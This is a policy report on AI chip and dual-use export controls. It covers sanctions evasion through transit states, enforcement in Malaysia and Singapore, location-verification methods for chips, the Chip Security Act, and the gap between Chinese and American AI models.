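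*From sanctions to price surges*, a Bank of Finland paper, found that the median price Russia paid for sanctioned goods from China rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 per cent while the quantity fell by 13 per cent, so the average price roughly doubled. Because prices rose, import values understate how much Russia's supply of goods was reduced. For example, a buyer who spends half as much as before, at prices 50 per cent higher, gets a third of the goods.

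The disagreement is about why prices rose. The Bank of Finland paper treats the increases as strong evidence that sanctions limited Russia's access to the goods. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (2025), from the French research centre CEPII, attributes the overall rise mainly to exporters increasing their margins rather than to the cost of getting round sanctions. For example, a Chinese toolmaker can charge Russia more because its German competitor has left, even without customs inspections.

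Middlemen probably explain more of the increase on the routes through the neighbours. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the average price of exports from Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to Russia rose about 70 per cent, while the price of European exports to those countries rose about 3 per cent. Some of the 70 per cent could reflect a shift towards more expensive products.

### Pressure on banks and on transit states

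Diplomatic pressure alone had a short-lived effect in Turkey. JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve* reports that the transit of European goods to Russia stopped abruptly after the US secretary of state visited in early 2023, then resumed in April.

In December 2023 President Biden issued an order that allowed the United States to impose sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb cites reports that banks in Turkey, China, the UAE and Central Asia then delayed or refused Russian payments. A bank that needs dollars has much more to lose from sanctions than a newly created trading company.

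Several flows of battlefield goods to Russia later collapsed:

| Exporter | Goods | Peak month | Later month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | High-priority goods | $38 million, December 2022 | $4.1 million, August 2024 |
| India | Electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras | $137 million, August 2024 | $7 million, September 2024 |
| Malaysia | Mechanical and optical parts | $20 million, August 2024 | Under $1 million in most of 2025 |

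The Indian figures fell fastest. In July 2024 the US Treasury reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association to warn its members about such payments. Risinger and colleagues see the fall as a sign of the threat's power, though the end of one large order could also produce a sudden drop. They don't identify a cause for the Malaysian fall.

Turkey is the best test of whether the trade simply moved to other routes. In the first quarter of 2024, its exports of dual-use goods to Russia and neighbouring countries together fell by 40 per cent, according to Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*, which cites the Financial Times, so exports to the neighbours did not make up for the loss. Turkey later blocked direct exports of high-priority goods to Russia, but not exports to Kazakhstan or Azerbaijan, and The Moscow Times (2024) reported that some of the goods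 were thought to be going there instead. This roughly fits the two-route example, since threatening banks with sanctions makes many routes more expensive, while a block at one border leaves the others open.

In the ifo research, indirect European exports of battlefield goods to Russia ran at 13 to 24 per cent of the pre-war level until January 2024. *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) attributes a later fall to 8 per cent, a further cut of between two-fifths and two-thirds, to stronger enforcement and political pressure on intermediary countries. The EU had also closed gaps in its own bans, so the banks' actions can't explain the whole fall. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the premium Russia paid China did not rise immediately after the bank order, which makes it harder to attribute the fall in exports to higher costs.

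The effect may not last, either. Eurasianet's *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* (2026) cites research showing that flows of some battlefield goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose in 2025. The most useful figures are also missing. The UAE publishes no product-level trade data, and Kazakhstan's figures for these goods stop in February 2024. Even if all of Turkey's trade shifted to China, the change would be hard to see, because China exported $377 million of high-priority goods to Russia in July 2024 alone, ten times Turkey's peak.

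Russia could replace many Western parts with Chinese ones, but China can't yet get substitutes for Nvidia's best chips from another country, so blocking a route for AI chips should hurt more. But threatening banks with sanctions is harder in this case. Sanctions on a major Chinese bank could stop American companies from paying their suppliers, as Deccan Herald explains, and the 2023 order covers Russia's military industry, not Chinese data centres. Enforcement for AI chips therefore depends more on investigators and transit states.

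### How much can BIS enforce abroad?

BIS has few staff in the places where chips change hands. In June 2025 it had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30, according to Axios (2025). Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counted nine foreign postings, with one officer responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australia. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad and was asking for 65, its head told Congress (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The totals of 12 and 25 may not cover exactly the same jobs, so the number of officers may not have doubled.

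The same request would raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669. Congress doesn't always approve such increases. For the 2026 fiscal year, BIS asked for $303 million for the whole agency and, by Mondaq's figures, got $235 million. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

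BIS's fines have grown much faster than its enforcement budget. It imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, more than two and a half times its enforcement unit's budget for the 2026 financial year. According to Roll Call (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would bring in enough in fines to cover their cost.

However, fines are a poor measure of control over AI chips. Kessler's three main examples are a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, a $95 million penalty for Cadence over chip-design software, and the Bosch case. All three companies are large and have American business to protect. A shell company in Kuala Lumpur may have no assets left by the time an investigator finds it, and an agent who stops its shipment brings in no money.

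### Malaysia's permit rule and airport seizure

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or moves them through the country, to give 30 days' notice if they know or believe the chips may be used for a restricted activity. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $5 million), and an individual faces up to ten years in prison.

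Malaysia's rule on advanced AI chips is much narrower than many reports suggest. It is a catch-all control under the Strategic Trade Act, which defines a restricted activity as one that supports weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) points out that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect such a use needn't give notice. The trade ministry may apply the rule more widely, since it said the aim was to prevent evasion of American controls. But a trader who sends servers to a Chinese company for a shopping chatbot has a good argument that the rule doesn't apply.

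The rule also covers only chips that are moving, so it doesn't make a data centre in Johor disclose who is renting its chips.

On 5 June 2026 Malaysian customs officers opened a consignment in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The paperwork listed computer parts, but the officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit, or about $13 million. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that the servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another. Customs didn't name either country, the chipmaker or the smugglers.

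The seizure shows that Malaysian officers can find AI servers in a free zone. But customs can act on a false description whatever the chips are for, so the seizure doesn't show that the 2025 rule works. If each server held eight chips, officers seized 576 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China.

### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore has gone further by using its ordinary criminal law. Prosecutors allege that executives of the Aperia Group, a local cloud business, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers that went to others. The alleged offence is lying to the supplier, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone broke an export law or that the servers reached China. Ministers have said the servers went on to Malaysia, which may not have been their final destination.

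The first charges came in February 2025, after an anonymous tip-off. In July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies, and police barred the sale of a S$55 million house, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. A fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, faced 41 charges in November. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that two companies linked to him bought 917 servers from Aperia for more than $100 million. That is about $109,000 each, less than half the price of the H100 servers in the Earthmade indictment, so some may have held weaker chips or none. The authorities say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. No court has decided the case, and Shi's next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

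Fraud law leaves a gap because it requires a victim. If a supplier's own staff know where the servers are going, as American prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, it is harder to say that anyone deceived the supplier. A buyer that was honest when it bought the servers, but changes its mind and sells them a year later, may not have lied to anyone.

### The other transit states

Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia, India and the UAE differ from Malaysia and Singapore, and from each other:

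- **Thailand** has a comprehensive law but, when the Peddling Peril Index team looked, no visible licensing process. Its exports of battlefield goods to Russia reached a record $32 million in February 2025, the last month with data.
- **Vietnam** has weaker laws, yet its exports of such goods to Russia plummeted after the invasion. Companies may have made that decision themselves, since the fall is not evidence of official checks.
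- **Indonesia** is on BIS's list of countries with a high diversion risk, but there is too little public evidence to say how well it enforces anything.
- **India** has no general policy of following Western sanctions, but its trade in sensitive goods with Russia shrank within weeks of the warning to its banks.
- **The UAE** accepts close American supervision of its approved AI buyers. It is much less open about other trade, and the Kyiv researchers estimate that about 5 per cent of Russia's battlefield imports came through it in 2023.

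A country's record of controlling goods bound for Russia is only a rough guide to how it will treat chips bound for China, because the traders, officials and political consequences may all differ.

### Why a state may choose not to enforce

Transit trade can be worth a lot to a small economy. Chupilkin and colleagues calculated that the extra trade with Western countries in 2022 was equivalent to 8 to 11 per cent of GDP in Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. Most of that is the value of the goods, not income, but local haulage firms, warehouses and banks earned something from it. Malaysia has more to gain from investment in data centres, some of which depend on Chinese customers. Strict enforcement would cost Malaysia money, while the security benefit would go mostly to the United States.

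Governments may also want to stay neutral. Turkey never joined the sanctions on Russia, and a South-East Asian government that searches cargo for the United States risks a quarrel with China, a major trading partner. Even a government that wants to help may have no domestic law that makes the shipments a crime, which is why Singapore relies on fraud charges and Malaysia on a rule about weapons of mass destruction.

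The supplier can punish a state that won't help with enforcement, but this also has drawbacks for the supplier. Edward Fishman, a former US Treasury official quoted by Deccan Herald, doubts that Washington wants to strain its relations with the UAE or China over companies that defy its threats.

Some of the weakness lies with the suppliers. The EU's bans of 2022 and 2023 left gaps, and Scheckenhofer and colleagues estimate that they raised the cost of trade by only 19 per cent, far less than a fully enforced ban would have. Brookings describes the suspicious exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus as a rounding error for German and Italian exporters, so the EU could have acted sooner with little loss to them.

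The United States has been inconsistent in its chip controls. For eighteen months it kept a worldwide licence requirement but did not enforce it. It also published and then paused the "Affiliates Rule", which extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own. The law firm Miller & Chevalier says the US increasingly uses export controls as a tool of foreign policy. In January 2026 it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China with conditions, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. If a Malaysian officer had found H200s bound for Shanghai that spring, they would have been chips that Washington was willing to sell there under those conditions.

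Nobody has measured how much diversion this inconsistency caused. It probably mattered most before November 2026, when even strict Malaysian customs officers had no American permit to ask for.

### Why seizure counts mislead

The seizure figures that officials like to report depend on both how much smugglers send and what share of it inspectors catch. In the two-route example, strict checks in A alone reduce its seizures from four servers to none, because every buyer switches to B. A would report zero seizures whether total deliveries had fallen by a third or by 4 per cent. When both states check strictly, A's seizures rise to ten and deliveries fall the most.

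Seizure counts depend on how much a state inspects as well as how much is smuggled, so a state that inspects nothing reports no seizures even if smuggling is common. The 72 servers seized in Malaysia could have been the only large shipment that month or one of fifty, and a second seizure next year could mean that inspections had improved or that smuggling had increased.

A random sample of shipments and regular price data from the Chinese grey market would both be more useful. The sample would show what share of shipments are illegal, including those nobody suspected. If checks are working, smuggled servers should become scarcer in Shenzhen and more expensive relative to the same servers sold openly in Singapore. Price alone isn't enough, because a surge in Chinese demand would raise it too.

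## Which checks work after a chip has been sold?

Random sampling also works on chips that have already reached their buyer. BIS could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. That would show where the chips are, but not who is using them or for what. A chip can be in the data centre named on its licence while a company in Beijing trains a model on it. A customer with no Chinese owner can also switch from forecasting the weather to designing weapons.

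*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten checks that BIS, exporters or auditors could have running within about a year.

| Check | What it tests | Effectiveness | Maturity | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Where | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Where | High | Established | Invasive |
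| Fixed video cameras | Where | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Where | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Where | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location check | Where | High | Novel | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | Who | Medium | Established | Not invasive |
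| Audits of customer checks | Who | Medium | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | What for | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing supplied | What for | Medium | Novel | Relatively invasive |

A "high" rating means even a state-backed buyer would find the check hard to evade. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement rather than tests, and a couple look generous. American prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants deceived inspectors, so a visit isn't always as reliable as its rating suggests. The delay-based check needs software on the owner's machines, yet the researchers label it "not invasive", a term they otherwise keep for checks that use public or already reported information.

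Only location checks score "high", because a chip is a physical object with a serial number. Evidence about a company's owners and plans comes mostly from documents, many of which the company supplies.

### Inspections and return requests

Before an inspection, the data centre sends its licence, a list of serial numbers and a map of its racks. The inspectors match a random sample of chips to the list and check that the machines work. Inspectors need a reliable record of which chips should be there, and BIS often lacks one. Its licence and export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has now. Only data centres in a pre-approval scheme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

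Return requests would let BIS check chips without sending an inspector. BIS would choose a serial number at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Staff there would check it and send it back. A chip that arrived by the deadline was probably already in the country.

The number of requests needed depends on what share of the chips is missing. Suppose 5 per cent of a site's chips are missing. Each request has a 95 per cent chance of picking a chip that is still there, so *n* requests have a 0.95ⁿ chance of finding nothing wrong. BIS would need 45 requests for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss. If half the chips are missing, four requests give it a 94 per cent chance.

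Avellar and Grunewald expect return requests to add little to a data centre's normal work, because operators already replace about nine in every 2,000 such chips each year. Four requests would add little, but 45 would be five times a year's normal replacements at a site with 2,000 chips and half at a site with 20,000. Return requests therefore suit large sites and large losses. To look for small losses, an inspector on site can check 45 serial numbers without removing anything.

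### How a signal's delay limits a chip's distance

A delay-based check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key.
2. A "landmark" server, at a known location, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and records the round-trip time.
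5. The server converts that time into a maximum distance.

The conversion relies on the speed of light. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each kilometre between server and chip adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip, as Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, calculate. Each millisecond of round trip therefore allows at most 100 kilometres of distance:

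maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from it in 4 milliseconds. At the speed signals travel through optical fibre, the chip is at most 400 kilometres from the server. It can't be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away and a signal would take about 20 milliseconds to get there and back. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 50% faster than in fibre, the limit would be only 600 kilometres.

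The same answer doesn't prove that the chip is in Johor. Kuala Lumpur, the Indonesian island of Batam and part of Sumatra are also within 400 kilometres of Singapore. A second landmark in Kuala Lumpur would add another circle, and the chip would have to be inside both, but the overlap would still be too large to identify an address.

A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometres from the server, so the check can't rule out Hainan, in China. But the chip could still be in Johor, because indirect cable routes and busy networks add delay.

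Delays also vary from one message to the next, so the operator of the check has to choose a cut-off. If 100,000 chips are each tested once a day, a cut-off that accepts 99.9 per cent of honest replies will produce about 100 false alarms a day. Repeating the test would clear most of them, as long as the delays were random.

The check works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it provides no information while servers are in a lorry, a warehouse or a free zone, where many of the diversions in court records took place. A registry of expected installation dates would help, because BIS could then ask about a chip that had never responded.

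### Checking the user and the purpose

Exporters already collect a customer's name, address and accounts. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would also have them identify the customer's ultimate owners and directors, and run an automated search of company records for links to restricted organisations. These checks can stop a bad sale, but they don't monitor the buyer afterwards. An independent audit would then test whether the exporter had done them. The November 2026 rule already makes suppliers ask how data centres vet their own customers, so auditors could examine whether suppliers had asked.

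It is harder to check what chips are used for. An auditor can ask why a small biology laboratory needs thousands of chips, but a company with a plausible business could still use them for military work. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on somebody being able to verify end use after the sale but don't provide a way to do it.

Cloud companies' billing records offer a partial answer, since they already show how many chips each customer used and for how long. From these an auditor can estimate the total computing a customer received:

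operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

At 40 per cent of peak, a customer running 2,000 H100s for 10 days performs about 6.8 × 10²³ operations, the same as a customer running 200 H100s for 100 days. Only the first would exceed BIS's data-centre threshold of 759 H100s, because the threshold limits capacity at any one time. A regulator couldn't tell which customer had crossed it from an audit that reported only total operations, so the audit would need to record the number of chips as well.

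Software can also distinguish AI training from other work, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody in those tests was trying to hide anything. Detecting training also doesn't show whether the model will recommend videos or select military targets. A meter built into the chip could count operations more reliably, but it doesn't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

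### Nvidia's location software

Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters story from December 2025, described an optional Nvidia program that would estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. It is free, and customers install it themselves. Nvidia says the software only reads data from the machines and can't change their settings.

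Nvidia's software can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The H100s and H200s in the Gatekeeper case belong to the generation before Blackwell. The software can monitor them but can't provide the same proof, although researchers have built a basic delay-based check for the H100.

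*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, about a third of the number approved for Qatar alone.

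TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain exactly how it would verify locations in audits. Nvidia also hasn't said what will happen to a company that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The number of chips covered is a poor measure of how well the software prevents diversion, since the companies most willing to install it probably have the least to hide.

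### The Chip Security Act, auditors and the BIS budget

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. A House committee unanimously approved a later version in March 2026. The June text, in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year and a wider choice of methods, including delay-based checks, periodic on-site audits, and statements by American companies that keep continuous control of their chips. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and keep a register of each chip's location and user.

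Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced. The objection is sound because a sample or a short deadline is useful only if the owner can't predict it. The department could fix this in its regulations without a new law.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The act isn't law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline, chips may not need the new checks until the end of 2027.

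BIS can't do all these checks alone with its few officers abroad. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, nearly twice what it got for 2026, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They propose letting BIS accredit private auditors, but no accreditation system exists. If exporters choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose customers, so BIS would have to repeat some audits itself.

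### Who pays?

Delay-based checks would cost chip designers the most, though the amount would be small for them. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At $30,000 per chip, the upper figure is the price of about 420 chips. Customer checks require staff time from exporters on every high-risk sale, and small resellers have fewer sales over which to spread the expense.

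Inspections and return requests take up data centres' staff time, require records and put chips briefly out of use. Data centres may also benefit. Richard Rudometkin, of an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his vetted customers now face "an entirely new layer of compliance" because of the November licences. He would gladly adopt Nvidia's software if it helped them win approval.

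Inspections burden host states more politically than financially. Host states have to let foreign inspectors in or send their own, and a discovery may embarrass them. A delay-based check requires much less of a host government, which is probably one reason the US government likes it.

### The objections

Nvidia's main objection has been about security. In August 2025 it called a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company cited the Clipper Chip, a failed American encryption device from the 1990s with built-in government access. The argument is strong against a switch that can disable a chip, because a hacker might learn to use it, but weaker against a timing check, which disables nothing. According to the June text, nothing in the act directs the department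 to require a kill switch or hardware changes. But Rajaraman and colleagues propose a chip that stops working until it passes its next location test, and Nvidia's objection applies fully to that design.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the act's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America carries an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia privately told one of the act's sponsors that tracking was technically feasible, and Nvidia itself now plans to require it.

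Data-centre customers worry about privacy. A timing check reveals a chip's approximate location but nothing about the work it does. Fleet Intelligence collects more, including how heavily customers use their chips, which could interest a competitor. Regulators could address this concern by asking only for location and identity. The June text also requires the department to work out how its rules would apply in countries with privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders.

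Foreign governments may see the checks as an American agency supervising machines on their soil. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, which Nvidia denies. Rudometkin worries that the November rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". Supporters can reply that buyers accept the conditions when they buy the chips, though a country with no other source of advanced chips has little choice. Joint inspections led by local officers would better address this objection.

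Opponents also fear losing sales. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, says that strict American satellite rules in 1998 led foreign companies to market satellites without American parts. It adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. But Washington already restricts American chips in China, so those sales don't show that a buyer in Brazil would reject a chip because it reports its location. The satellite rules were also far stricter, because they treated commercial satellites as munitions. The June text lets the department waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

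### Does helping recipient governments improve enforcement?

A recipient state can do some of the checking itself, and others can help it learn how. The US State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security programme trains licensing and customs officers abroad, advises on laws and supplies inspection equipment. The European Union runs a similar programme. Many countries also copy the EU's control list instead of writing their own.

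There is little evidence that foreign help improves enforcement. Kazakhstan has received American help since the 1990s and has strong laws on paper, yet sanctioned goods flowed through it to Russia in 2022. Several central European countries built working systems with American help, but they were also joining the EU, which required them to adopt its rules. Malaysia has taken part in foreign training. It missed the centrifuge parts in 2003 but caught a shipment of AI servers in 2026. That looks like progress, though servers are easier to recognise than centrifuge parts.

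Together, these cases suggest that outside help more reliably gets laws passed than it makes governments willing to enforce them. Programmes tend to count the officers they have trained, which doesn't show whether those officers find more illicit shipments. A better test would be to send marked shipments through several ports, only some of which had received training, and compare how many each port stopped.

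Sharing customs data may be more useful, because it doesn't depend on an officer opening the right box. Economists spotted goods that never reached Russia's neighbours by comparing exporters' trade records with the neighbours' own. Customs codes are too broad to track AI servers this way, but serial numbers would work. Gigabyte used them to trace the Shanghai rack, though only after somebody had found it. If Taiwan and Malaysia exchanged serial numbers at each shipment, they could discover a missing server within weeks.

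### Why the checks stop at hardware

All the location checks rely on a chip being in only one place at a time, so they can't track model weights, which can be copied to many places. A data centre could pass an inspection with every serial number accounted for the day after a customer copied a trained model to Beijing. A landmark server can't locate a file by timing its reply, because the file has no secret key built into it and runs equally well on another machine.

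Audits of computing use come closest to tracking the spread of models, since they can show that a customer has used enough computing to train a large one. But by then the weights may have been copied elsewhere, and billing records don't show what the model can do. Checks on chips also don't track know-how, which engineers can take to a new job without moving any chips.

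## Do restrictions slow the spread or move buyers to other suppliers?

Supporters of chip restrictions expect them to hold rivals back, while critics expect buyers to find another supplier or make their own chips. Most of the evidence comes from China, the one restricted buyer with both a large AI industry and its own chipmakers. So far it suggests that Nvidia's best chips are hard to replace, and that a government worried about dependence may reject them even when the US allows the sale.

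### Restrict, sell or share

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to restrict supply and says his aim is to keep chips that help build weapons away from hostile armed forces. His committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for a bill on chip sales to China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, makes the best case for protecting the American lead. In a letter reported in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he argued that progress in AI depends on total computing power, so selling many slightly older chips could still give the lead away. The case for restricting supply assumes that China can't replace the missing chips for years and that the shortage slows its models.

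When President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025, he said they would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips (Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025)). Supporters of selling to the Gulf and South-East Asia add that a country whose data centres run on Nvidia's chips and software will find it expensive to switch suppliers, and so will accept American conditions. The case for selling therefore depends on American sales displacing Chinese ones, and on dependence giving Washington influence that it can use.

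The case for openness has two versions. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued in a July 2024 essay that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, whose spies could steal them anyway. A year later China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Both men had an interest in arguing for openness, since Meta doesn't depend on selling access to its models and China is the main target of American controls. Zuckerberg's version assumes that recipients will soon get something nearly as good whatever suppliers do. Li's is partly a judgement about fairness, but it also assumes that denying access harms poorer countries more than it improves anyone's safety.

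### Late models at Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. Moonshot has been releasing a major model every six months, most recently Kimi K3 in July, but expects the next gap to be a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That would delay Kimi K4 from about January 2027 to the middle of that year or later. These details come from unnamed insiders quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report published by The Business Times.

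The new computing rule can't have caused much of Zhipu's delay so far, because it took effect only on 19 November and gave existing operators until February to get a licence. One insider blamed the delay partly on American developers' defences against distillation, but also thought the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Lin, argues that chip restrictions and defences against distillation should work at different speeds. Pre-training gives a model its basic abilities and takes enormous computing power, so a chip shortage delays new flagships. Distilled answers are most useful in post-training, which refines the model for particular tasks, so defences against distillation first affect the smaller updates between flagships.

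Moonshot has reacted to both measures by looking for other sources of American technology. It reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and it is trying to rent more computing power in Europe. An insider said that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

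Most estimates count the months between the release of a Chinese model and the release of the American model it matches. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated Zhipu's June 2026 model about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The table includes DeepSeek's estimate for its own model, from the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, and a journalist's estimate, from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

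| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | The same model | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

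Some analysts think the gap between American and Chinese models has closed. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But even a small difference in scores can take months to close. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. K3 then trailed only two American models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index and the best American one 65, though the company had changed its method since July.

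The measured gap also depends on the test. On a public maths contest, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5. On CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, they scored 41.7 and 80.1. The maths contest is too easy to separate the best models, and developers can train on published questions. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

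None of these figures measures what chip restrictions have achieved, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. The gap also reflects differences in spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, and smaller companies would have trailed even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. In April 2026, after a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said that controls had strengthened the American lead, but outsiders can't check the evidence.

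### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

Huawei reportedly made 200,000 AI chips in 2024, while Nvidia lawfully delivered about a million to China (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Huawei's capacity for 2026 is about 750,000 chips, according to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting held by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the transcript. Liang reportedly wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but got 16,000 (Tom's Hardware, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). He expected the shortage to last about three years.

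Huawei's newer chips aren't all faster at arithmetic. The Ascend 910C performs about 752 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a total processing performance (TPP, trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length) of about 12,000. The upcoming Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 8,000. Nvidia's Rubin performs 35,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 140,000, more than 17 times that of the 950DT. The 950DT may still be better than the 910C for running large models because its memory is faster.

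The drop in total processing performance (TPP) fits Moolenaar's prediction that Huawei would take a step backwards once it had to rely on Chinese factories. TSMC probably made more than 2 million processor dies for Huawei's earlier Ascend chips, on orders from companies that turned out to be fronts for Huawei. In mid-2025, fewer than half the chips from SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, reportedly worked, compared with about 90 per cent of TSMC's at the same level of technology.

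Software is another obstacle to switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Blablová and Rahman report complaints that CANN crashes often and is poorly documented, and Huawei has sent engineers to help big customers move their code. DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia for training, but it used Ascends to run finished models. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

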